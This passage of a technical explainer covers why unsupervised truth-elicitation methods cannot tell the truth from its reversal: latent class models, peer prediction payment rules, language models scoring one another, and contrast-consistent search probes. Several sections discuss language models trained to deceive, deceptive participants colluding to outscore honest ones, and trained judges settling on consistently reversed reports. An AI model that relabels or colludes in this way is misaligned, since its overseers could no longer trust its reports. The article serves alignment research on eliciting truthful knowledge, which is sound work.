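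Walter and Irwig apply the model to three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. All three found nothing in 1,513 men, and all three found thickening of the lung lining in 34. The model estimates that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases and had false-positive rates between 1% and 3.5%. Because there were so few cases, the miss rates have large standard errors, from 11 to 17 percentage points.

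A reversed solution fits these counts equally well. In it, 94.6% of the men have thickened linings, the radiologists miss at least 96% of them, and they report thickening in most of the healthy men. We reject this solution because we expect radiologists to do better than chance. Walter and Irwig started their calculation from the majority opinion, which led it towards the sensible solution.

### More than two classes

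Counting unknowns works for three raters and two classes, but it can mislead in other cases. Allman and colleagues describe an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no observations. The model has 14 unknowns, fewer than the 15 dimensions of the observable distributions. But it can produce only a 13-dimensional set of those distributions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

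Kruskal's theorem gives a reliable condition. For each of three conditionally independent views, make a table with one row per class, showing how often each value of the view occurs in that class. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every class has a positive share and

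I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

the data determine the class shares and all three tables, up to label swapping. For two classes the ranks must add up to 6, so each must be 2. This only requires each view's values to have different frequencies in the two classes. Unlike the two-view condition, it doesn't require any value to settle the class with certainty.

When there are more than three views, Allman and colleagues group them into three bundles and apply the theorem to the bundles. They show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 yes-or-no views are enough for K classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. So three views are enough for two classes, and nine for the ten handwritten digits. With nine views, two of the bundles contain four views each. Each of these bundles has 16 possible values, so it can reach rank 10, and the ninth view adds rank 2, for the required total of 22. The result holds for all parameter values except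 a set of measure zero, which a randomly chosen model has zero probability of falling in. It also assumes that we know the number of classes.

The number three also appears when error rates may differ from one example to the next. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) consider noisy labels that are independent given the true class and share the same error rates. They prove that, for a single example, three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify these rates up to permutation. One label is too few. An example labeled "positive" 70% of the time might be certainly positive, with a 30% error rate, or positive with probability 0.7, with error rates of 10% for positives and 23.3% for negatives.

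Most datasets have only one label per example, but a method can take two more from the example's nearest neighbours if all three share a true class. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99% of examples met this condition when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, which are what the method is meant to replace. With a network trained on noisy labels, the figure was usually around 80%.

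### When views share their mistakes

A third view helps only if its errors are independent of the others'. Suppose three views are each right 80% of the time, but view 3 copies view 2. Then c₂₃ = 1, while c₁₂ and c₁₃ are still 0.36. The formula gives view 1 an accuracy of 0.68 and views 2 and 3 an accuracy of 1.0, or 0.32 and 0 under the opposite orientation. These figures measure agreement with the copied verdict instead of the latent label, so choosing the right orientation won't correct them. Walter and Irwig raise a milder version of this concern about their radiologists. Readers 1 and 3 were estimated to be more accurate than reader 2, but the counts are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3.

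Four raters allow a partial check, because they provide 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, and the six extra frequencies can be used to test the model's fit. Even a perfect fit shows only that some two-class label explains the verdicts. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that if both views in the startup example include the chief executive's sex, conditional independence fails unless the label is redefined to include it. Contrast pairs also violate conditional independence, because their two members share almost all their wording.

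Neural networks can agree on labels and still be wrong, as a recent clustering method shows. In *Cohort Organized Learning* (O'Shea and Monzani, 2026), several networks take the place of Dawid and Skene's raters and learn from one another's labels. In one test, with a term that discouraged constant answers, five networks sorted the same 64 points into three reasonable groups but misplaced some where the true classes overlapped. O'Shea and Monzani report that in practice all the networks agree on the labels. Dawid and Skene's procedure, applied to these labels, would therefore rate all five networks as almost faultless, even on the points they misplaced.

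## Can people or models be paid to report the truth rather than a relabelling of it?

The radiologists in Walter and Irwig's study presumably reported what they saw, but people who answer questions for money can guess or lie and still collect the fee if nobody can check their answers. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for this situation, in which each person's payment depends on how their reports compare with other people's. Typical questions are whether a restaurant was noisy, whether a picture is violent, or what grade a fellow student's essay deserves.

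A respondent's signal is what they privately observe, for example that the restaurant seemed noisy. A strategy is a rule for turning signals into reports. Honesty is the strategy of reporting every signal unchanged. A set of strategies, one per respondent, is an equilibrium if nobody can expect to earn more by changing only their own strategy. The prior gives the probability of each combination of signals before anyone has observed anything.

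### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Rewarding agreement alone brings back the problem of constant answers, because everyone can say "yes" without looking. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy for yes-or-no questions in 2013, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains it. In the smallest version, Ann and Ben both answer question 1, Ann also answers question 2, and Ben also answers question 3. Each earns a point if they agree on question 1, and loses a point if Ann's answer to question 2 matches Ben's answer to question 3. They don't know in advance which question has which role. The penalty offsets the agreement that would occur by chance.

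Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which both respondents see "yes" on 40% of questions, both see "no" on 30%, and they differ on the remaining 30%, split evenly. Each therefore sees "yes" 55% of the time. If both are honest, their answers to the same question match with probability 0.7, and their answers to different questions match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The expected payment is the difference, 0.195.

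| Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Expected payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always "yes" | Always "yes" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Reversed | Honest | 0.300 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |

The rule makes constant answers worthless and penalises a respondent who reverses alone, but if both respondents swap "yes" and "no", they earn as much as if both were honest. Every payment stays the same, not just the average, because two answers match after a joint swap exactly when they matched before it. Suppose Ann answers "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2, while Ben answers "yes" to questions 1 and 3. Each earns one point. If both reverse all their answers, they still agree on question 1, and Ann's answer to question 2 still differs from Ben's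 answer to question 3, so each still earns one point.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, whatever strategies respondents use, none of them earns more than if everyone reported honestly, provided that each signal is right at least half the time. This condition concerns the signals respondents see, not what they report, so it doesn't help the payer notice that all of them have reversed their reports.

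### Why no payment rule can break the tie

In a permutation strategy profile, everyone renames their signals in the same way and then behaves as if the renamed signals were the real ones. With two possible answers, the only such profile besides honesty is the one in which everyone swaps the two. A permutation strategy profile that is also an equilibrium is called a permutation equilibrium.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that these profiles are a problem for every payment rule that uses no knowledge of the prior. For any strategy profile s and any renaming π, let π(s) be the renamed profile.

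1. The profile s is a strict equilibrium under every prior if and only if π(s) is. (In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changes strategy alone expects to lose money.)
2. For each respondent, there is at least one prior under which π(s) pays at least as much as s.

If s is honesty, no such rule can always pay honest respondents strictly more than respondents who relabel. The only exceptions are trivial rules under which an honest report doesn't depend on the signal.

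The proof compares situations that the payer can't distinguish. Suppose that respondents find 70% of restaurants noisy in Northtown and 30% in Southtown, and that the two towns are otherwise identical once "noisy" and "quiet" change places. Reversed reports from Northtown then look exactly like honest reports from Southtown. A payer who doesn't know which town the reports come from must pay the same for both. Write H for the expected payment for honesty and R for the payment for reversal, with N and S for the towns. If honesty paid strictly more in both towns, then

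H(N) > R(N) = H(S) > R(S) = H(N),

which is impossible because H(N) can't exceed itself. With more than two answers the chain is longer, but repeating any renaming eventually restores the original names, so it ends in the same contradiction. The first part of the theorem holds because respondents in the two situations also have the same beliefs about one another's reports. If nobody can gain by deviating in one, nobody can in the other.

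A payer can still favour one of the names, for example by paying everyone a bonus for each restaurant that most reports call noisy. Like the earlier rule of calling the larger group true, this helps only a payer who already knows something about the prior. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, a rule they had previously designed with Katrina Ligett uses a known prior to pay strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other on yes-or-no questions.

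Without such knowledge, a payment rule can at best make honesty pay strictly more than everything except a relabelling. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) comes close with a rule that rewards individuals for agreeing and the whole group for disagreeing. Under this rule, honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all respondents use the same strategy, except for permutation equilibria, which pay the same.

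### When each respondent can use a different renaming

The theorem allows even more ties if the payer can't assume that the respondents are interchangeable. If the payer knows that the prior is symmetric, meaning that exchanging two respondents leaves it unchanged, the theorem covers only renamings that everyone shares. Otherwise it also covers generalized permutation profiles, in which each respondent can have their own renaming. For ten people answering yes-or-no questions, that raises the number of profiles from 2 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

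In the numerical example, if only Ann reverses her reports, she reports "yes" 45% of the time and Ben 55%. A payer who knows that Ann and Ben are interchangeable can infer from this difference that something is wrong. But honest respondents may also differ. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, imagine three friends who watch a political debate and value different things in a speaker. If two of them usually name different winners, they may have different tastes, or one may be reversing every report.

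Asking respondents for more than an answer doesn't solve the relabelling problem. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, respondents also forecast how others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. If 60% say "yes" after a forecast of 50%, each "yes" scores ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their forecasts, the same 60% say "no" and still score 0.18 each.

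### Why people might tell the truth anyway

Kong and Schoenebeck don't consider these ties a serious weakness in practice. They call permutation equilibria "unnatural and risky" because respondents would have to coordinate closely, and they add in the framework paper that relabelling takes as much effort as reporting honestly.

Under the example's payment rule, if a share q of Ann's peers reverse their reports, honesty earns her 0.195 × (1 − 2q) per question on average, and reversal earns her the negative of that amount. If all her peers are honest, she loses 0.39 per question by reversing. If they all reverse, she earns 0.195 by reversing too, the same as if everyone were honest.

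People do coordinate when they have something to gain. In the original peer prediction scheme of 2005, the payer used each person's report to forecast another person's report and paid for the forecast's accuracy. Respondents could earn more by all giving the same convenient answer than by being honest, and Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment in which participants did this. If everyone reversed their reports instead, they would earn no more than by being honest and save no work, so the experiment doesn't undermine Kong and Schoenebeck's reply.

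A bigger danger with people may be that they coordinate on something else. Suppose two graders report only whether an essay is longer than 1,000 words, and half of the essays are. They agree on every essay and would agree by chance half the time, so each earns 0.5 per essay, compared with 0.195 for honest grading in the example. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it compares only strategies based on the intended signal. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to fix this by checking a random fraction of reports against the truth, but the payer must then be able to find out the truth for at least some questions.

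### Does the reply hold for components trained together?

Kong and Schoenebeck's reply concerns people. The following application to neural networks is an inference from the payment rule and not a published result.

Replace Ann and Ben with two probes that gradient descent trains together to increase their joint payment. Let u describe the first probe's strategy: 1 means that it always reports its signal, −1 that it always reports the opposite, and 0 that its reports are unrelated to the signal. Let v do the same for the second probe. The expected payment is then

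0.195 × u × v.

The slope of this payment is 0.195v with respect to u and 0.195u with respect to v. Each training step therefore moves each probe in the direction the other already leans, so the sum u + v moves away from zero while the difference shrinks. Both probes end up honest if the sum starts positive, as with 0.10 and −0.04, and both end up reversed if it starts negative, as with 0.04 and −0.10. If the starting weights are random and favour neither direction, each result occurs half the time.

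So the need to coordinate, which protects against relabelling among people, doesn't protect against it here, because the training procedure coordinates the probes without any communication or agreement between them. There is also no risk that one probe reverses alone, because the probes change together and any mismatch between them shrinks. Reversal still saves no effort, so training doesn't favour it, but training doesn't favour honest reports either.

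People already share a language, unlike new probes with random weights. Ann expects Ben to call noisy restaurants "noisy", so they can both be honest without arranging it. A language model trained on human text also has a convention to follow, since it has learnt how people use "yes" and "no". Training moves two such models towards 1 if they start at u = v = 0.6, but towards −1 if they start at −0.6, for example because earlier training made them deceptive.

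### Language models that score one another

Recent work on language models depends on a good starting point in this way. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have three models judge whether a fourth model's answers are correct. The researchers split a batch of answers into two halves. For each pair of judges, they count the four combinations of verdicts in each half and put the counts in a two-by-two table. A table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second has determinant ad − bc. The payment is the product of the two halves' determinants.

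With the proportions from the earlier example, each determinant would be 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975. If one judge reverses all its verdicts, both determinants become −0.0975, but their product is still about 0.0095, so a judge can reverse alone under this rule without being paid less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any departure from honesty lowers the payment unless it is a permutation of the truth.

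An assumption about where the judges start determines whether they report the truth or its reverse. Chen and colleagues restrict the judges to strategies close to a truthful reference strategy, and suggest starting from a suitably fine-tuned model and limiting how far each update can move it. They also state that training converges to a unique, truthful equilibrium. Since reversed judges earn the same reward, this equilibrium can be unique only among strategies close to the reference.

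In their experiments, the three judges began with accuracies of 83%, 57% and 60% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and ended at 85% or 86%. Their majority vote reached 87%, compared with 78% for the best alternative method. On GPQA, a much harder set, the judges' accuracies rose from 15–17% to 20–24%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method worked best where at least one judge answered most questions correctly from the start.

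Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score free-form answers, including the reasoning. A model called the expert estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, first without and then with another participant's answer to the same question. The second participant, called the source, earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

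If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria with equal payoffs. In equilibrium, the expert takes into account how the participants transform their answers, so a consistently relabelled answer is as informative as the original.

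Qiu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The scores came from the answers of four copies of one model, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so honest participants were in the majority from the start.

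Another experiment varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored worse than honest ones when only one was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The weaker expert thus made the method more robust, but Qiu and colleagues have no general explanation of when this will be enough. They prove theorems for a participant who deceives alone and leave collusion as an open problem.

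## How does the ambiguity arise in contrast-consistent search?

The jointly trained probes in the previous section were hypothetical, but contrast-consistent search (CCS) works similarly, applying a single probe to both members of each contrast pair.

### From a question to a prediction

Burns and colleagues give the example "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" The contrast pair for this question is x⁺, which ends in "positive", and x⁻, which ends in "negative".

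A language model then processes both texts, and CCS records the activations at the last word, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These differ systematically because the texts have different endings and because one is true and the other false. The probe could rely on the endings alone, giving a probability of 1 to every text that ends in "positive" and 0 to every text that ends in "negative". Its outputs for each pair would be opposite and confident, but it would classify every review as positive.

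To remove the effect of the ending, CCS subtracts the mean of each kind of text separately:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose that one activation is 6 for true texts ending in "positive" and 4 for false ones, and −4 for true texts ending in "negative" and −6 for false ones. If half the reviews are positive, the two groups' means are 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's mean from its activations leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. Another activation might leave −1 for true texts and 1 for false ones.

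This step needs a mixture of answers. If every review were positive, the means would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would leave 0 everywhere. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the labels in their datasets. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance using solutions to school mathematics problems. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did clearly worse than with a balanced set, as this reasoning predicts. To their surprise, when every solution was incorrect, it did as well as with a balanced set or better.

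Next, a linear probe turns each set of activations into a probability of being true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the list of weights, b shifts the threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of x⁺ and x⁻. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time. The second term is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one probability is 0. On its own, it would allow the probe to label everything false. The sum of the two terms is zero only when the probabilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1).

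Burns and colleagues start from random weights and make 1,000 passes over the data. They do this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which again takes no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates of the probability that the first answer is right:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, then p̃ is 0.85, and the answer is "positive".

### Two ways to reverse every answer

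Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, because the consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², doesn't depend on their order, and the confidence loss depends only on the smaller of the two. But the averaged prediction p̃ becomes ½[p⁻ + (1 − p⁺)] = 1 − p̃, so every answer reverses.

Replacing each probability p by 1 − p also reverses every answer. A linear probe can always do this exactly, by changing the sign of θ and b, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The consistency loss stays the same, since p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only changes its sign before squaring. The confidence loss can change, because it now depends on the larger of the original probabilities instead of the smaller. The total difference is

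L(p) − L(1 − p) = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|),

which is zero only when p⁺ + p⁻ = 1. In that case, replacing p by 1 − p is the same as swapping. Otherwise the two changes have different effects:

| Change | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Averaged prediction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | positive |
| Swap p⁺ and p⁻ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | negative |
| Replace p by 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.15 | negative |
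| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.85 | positive |

The loss is lower in the last two rows because their probabilities add up to 0.9 instead of 1.1, so it slightly favours probes that give low probabilities overall. This bias gives no clue to the orientation, because each contrast pair contains exactly one true text and one false one, whichever answers are correct. It would give a clue if most of the texts were false. In the table, a probe can reach a loss of 0.02 with either "positive" or "negative" as its answer, and the same is true of 0.05.

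A linear probe can't always produce the swapped probabilities, but it can if the two sets of activations are mirror images, φ̃(x⁻) = −φ̃(x⁺), as in the example with 1 and −1. Changing the sign of θ but not of b then swaps p⁺ and p⁻ exactly. Real activations are only roughly mirrored, so on a given dataset the best probe in one orientation may have a slightly lower loss than the best in the other. Training may then favour that orientation, but unlabelled data can't show whether it is the right one.

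Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, regard the preference for low probabilities as an accident of the formula. They replace the confidence loss with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

under which the pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) both have a total loss of 0.02. They prove that replacing p by 1 − p now leaves the loss exactly unchanged and reverses every answer. (The proof also covers reversing only some of the answers, which means that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss too.) With this correction, training from opposite starting weights produces opposite probes. If the random starting weights favour neither direction, half of all runs therefore end up with the wrong orientation.

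In practice, p⁺ and p⁻ often don't add up to 1. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that on test questions CCS probes often classify both texts in a pair as true or both as false. The test loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Accuracy remained high because the probe usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

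### Principal components have no preferred sign

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They applied PCA to the differences d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and chose the first answer when d had a positive component along that direction. In the earlier example, d is 2 when "positive" is right and −2 when "negative" is right.

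The top principal component is the unit vector w that maximizes the average of (w · d)². Since (−w · d)² = (w · d)², −w is an equally good solution, but it gives the opposite answer to every question. Which of the two the software returns depends on numerical conventions unrelated to truth.

This method doesn't mention consistency, but EleutherAI showed that it rewards consistency indirectly. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores of the two texts along w, then

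Var(z⁺ − z⁻) = Var(z⁺) + Var(z⁻) − 2Cov(z⁺, z⁻)

Suppose both variances are 1. The total is 3.6 if the scores tend to have opposite signs, with a covariance of −0.8, but only 0.4 if they tend to have the same sign, with a covariance of 0.8. PCA therefore favours directions along which the two texts get opposite scores, much as CCS does. Changing the sign of both scores leaves all three terms the same.

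The two methods also give similar results. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy and CCS 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues compared individual answers and found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain this similarity. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b, a small open model, removing each part of the loss in turn. On five datasets where full CCS averaged 87–100% accuracy, the consistency loss alone gave 60–70%, while the confidence loss alone gave 81–100%. The confidence loss is usually included to prevent the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But when Schouten and Bloem prevented this in two other ways at once, the consistency loss alone still reached only 58–74%.

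They conclude that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whether or not the direction is related to truth. Consistency is therefore informative only relative to how much the activations vary along the direction. PCA also finds the directions with the most variation.

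Schouten and Bloem then replace CCS with a method that needs no random starting weights. One version finds the unit direction for which the sum of z⁺z⁻ over all pairs is most negative. This direction is an eigenvector of a certain matrix, meaning that the matrix may stretch or flip it but doesn't otherwise turn it, and standard software can compute it directly. The new method matched CCS where CCS was reliable, scoring 94% on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 30 runs of CCS ranged from 49% to 90%, while the new method scored 82%.

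The calculation removes the variation between runs but not the ambiguity, because z⁺z⁻ stays the same when both scores change sign. The paper's CCS results also depend on a choice of orientation. All 30 runs scored about 99% on statements about which country a city is in. With a symmetric loss and random starting weights, about half of them should have scored near 1%, so something other than the loss must have set the orientation.

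### Reporting the better of two orientations

Burns and colleagues suggest that combining statements with "and" could in principle settle the orientation without labels. In their tests, however, they use the labels to pick the better orientation. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation" and apply it to CCS, PCA and a clustering method.

A short calculation gives the size of the boost for random guessing. On n questions, the accuracy of random guesses has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Choosing the better orientation turns every shortfall below 0.5 into an equal gain. For a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected score is therefore about

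0.5 + √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 0.5 + √(1/(2πn))

This gives the earlier figure of 52% for 400 questions and 54% for 100. Burns and colleagues' smallest test set has 200 questions about causes and effects, so its chance level is about 53%.

This effect practically disappears for a probe that is right 70% of the time. With 400 questions, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is 2.3 percentage points, so the wrong orientation has practically no chance of scoring higher, and the labels only determine which orientation to use.

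The convention also affects tests of whether a probe works on new kinds of questions. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews and tested it on their other datasets, where it averaged 71.8%, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. They take this as evidence that models may represent truth the same way across tasks. But if the labels are used to set the orientation separately for each test set, a high score shows only that the same boundary separates true from false there. The true statements could be on one side for reviews and on the other for news articles. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by choosing the orientation on half of the texts and keeping it for the other half, so a reversal between the halves would lower the score.

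Combining many probes doesn't remove the need for labels either. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. Each has an arbitrary sign, so they could cancel out when added together. In one version, the researchers add the probes one at a time and reverse any that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples. With 128 probes, this reduces the 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of signs to two, the aligned ensemble and its exact reverse, and the researchers still need labels to choose between them.

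### How well do random probes do?

A probe can score well above 50% without learning anything from the data. Roger tested the random weights from which CCS starts, without training them. He used two of Burns and colleagues' models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%.

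Luck on a finite test set can explain only about two percentage points of this. The rest is possible because the activations of true and false texts differ so much that many directions partly separate them. A random probe and its reverse are equally likely, so random probes with a fixed orientation would average exactly 50%. If half of them scored 75% and the other half 25%, choosing the better orientation for each would raise the average to 75%.

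Roger concludes that researchers should compare their methods with random probes instead of with 50% accuracy. Farquhar et al. and Canavan et al. adopted this baseline. In a reply to the post, Collin Burns agreed that the result was interesting but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. He added that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate by a factor of five. The baseline makes a score of 75% on an easy dataset much less impressive, but it doesn't show that CCS learns nothing.

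### The accuracy figures

Burns and colleagues tested CCS in 2022 on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the datasets. The table gives the accuracy for the other five:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | PCA | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
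| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Zero-shot means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Calibration shifts the threshold so that the model chooses each answer half the time. CCS was 4 points better on average, but much of that lead came from T5. On the other four models, CCS led by less than 2 points on average.

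The comparison also favours CCS because it uses the test labels to name the two groups CCS produces. A zero-shot answer needs no labels because it is already a word such as "positive". The 4-point lead therefore shows that CCS separates the two groups slightly better, but not that someone without labels would get better answers from it.

The strongest result in favour of CCS came from a test with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can find information that a model's answers don't reflect. However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than imitation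 of false statements.

More recent tests have been less favourable. In 2025, Wen and colleagues applied CCS to Llama 3 models and compared it with their own method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. CCS scored 67.0% to ICM's 77.0% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, 63.0% to 90.9% at recognising common misconceptions, and 53.0% to 68.0% at judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless.

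The CCS scores again use the better orientation, and also the model's best layer. On the 933 test examples of the chatbot task, choosing the better orientation would raise the accuracy of random guessing to 51.3%. Also choosing the best of ten layers would raise it to about 53% if the layers' errors were independent. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real effect is probably smaller, but CCS's score of 53.0% is still weak evidence that it had found anything on this task.

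## Can logic alone show which cluster is true?

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how one could tell which cluster is true without labels. If CCS puts two statements, x and x′, in different clusters, then one must be true and the other false, though we don't yet know which. Either way, "x and x′" is false and "x or x′" is true, so the cluster that receives the "and" sentence is the false one. They report no experiment on this.

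For example, group A of the eight statements includes "whales are mammals", and group B includes "Lyon is the capital of France".

| Statement | If A is the true group | If B is the true group |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | true | false |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | true |
| Whales are mammals and Lyon is the capital of France | false | false |
| Whales are mammals or Lyon is the capital of France | true | true |

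The last two rows are the same in both columns, so we know their truth values before we know the orientation. If a probe puts the "and" sentence in group B, then B is the false group, and the "or" sentence should be in A.

Joining two statements from the same group with "and" does not help show which group is true. "Whales are mammals and Paris is the capital of France" belongs in group A whether group A holds the true statements or the false ones.

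### Which connectives break the tie

Negation can't settle the orientation, because "whales are not mammals" belongs in group B whether A is the true group or the false one. The same holds for any connective f that is self-dual, meaning that flipping all its inputs always flips its output:

f(not x₁, …, not xₙ) = not f(x₁, …, xₙ)

Reversing a labelling flips the label of a compound sentence along with the labels of its parts. If the connective is self-dual, the flipped labels still fit its truth table, so the reversed labelling is as consistent as the original. Otherwise, the reversed labelling breaks the truth table for at least some inputs.

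| Connective | Inputs | Output | Output after flipping the inputs | Self-dual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | true | false | true | yes |
| At least two of three | true, true, false | true | false | yes |
| And | true, false | false | false | no |
| Or | true, false | true | true | no |
| Exactly one of two | true, false | true | true | no |
| If … then | true, true | true | true | no |

Longer sentences don't help if they contain only self-dual connectives. Flipping all the inputs flips the output of each inner connective, which flips the output of the outer one. So no combination of "not" and "at least two of three" can show which cluster is true.

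"Exactly one of these two statements is true" is more useful than "and" because the groups determine its truth value for any pair. It is true if the two statements come from different groups and false if they come from the same group.

A training score can include the rule that the probability of "x and x′" can't exceed the probability of either part. Suppose a probe follows this rule, giving 0.9 to x, 0.2 to x′ and 0.15 to "x and x′". The reversed probe gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85, so its probability for "x and x′" exceeds its probability for x by 0.75. Penalizing the excess would make the score asymmetric, so the earlier proof that renamed copies get the same score would no longer apply.

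### What if "and" meant "or"?

The other proof, that the unlabelled data are the same in both worlds, is harder to avoid. An "and" sentence is true only when both parts are true. If we swap "true" and "false" in that rule, we get the rule for "or" sentences, which are false only when both parts are false. Under a reversed labelling, "and" sentences therefore break their own rule and follow the rule for "or" instead.

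This exchange works throughout propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". If two compound sentences always have the same truth value, they still do after every "and" becomes "or" and every "or" becomes "and". For example, "P and (Q or R)" is equivalent to "(P and Q) or (P and R)", so "P or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "(P or Q) and (P or R)". Likewise, the law that "P and not P" is always false becomes the law that "P or not P" is always true.

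Suppose we sort sentences in an unknown language into two groups, A and B, one true and the other false. The language has two connectives, "ka" and "mo". When we join a statement from A to one from B, the "ka" sentence belongs in B and the "mo" sentence in A. This fits A being the true group, with "ka" meaning "and" and "mo" meaning "or", but it fits equally well if B is the true group and the meanings are swapped. We can't determine which is right by sorting more sentences of this kind.

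Logic alone therefore doesn't determine the orientation. The conjunction test works because we know what the English word "and" means and can use it to build statements whose truth value we know in advance. We don't need the groups for this, since "whales are mammals or whales are not mammals" is true whatever whales are. Such a sentence is an anchor, much like a labelled example, but labelling it takes no knowledge of the subject. In the SmartVault, people may be unable to tell whether the diamond is safe, but they know that "the diamond is safe and the diamond is not safe" is false.

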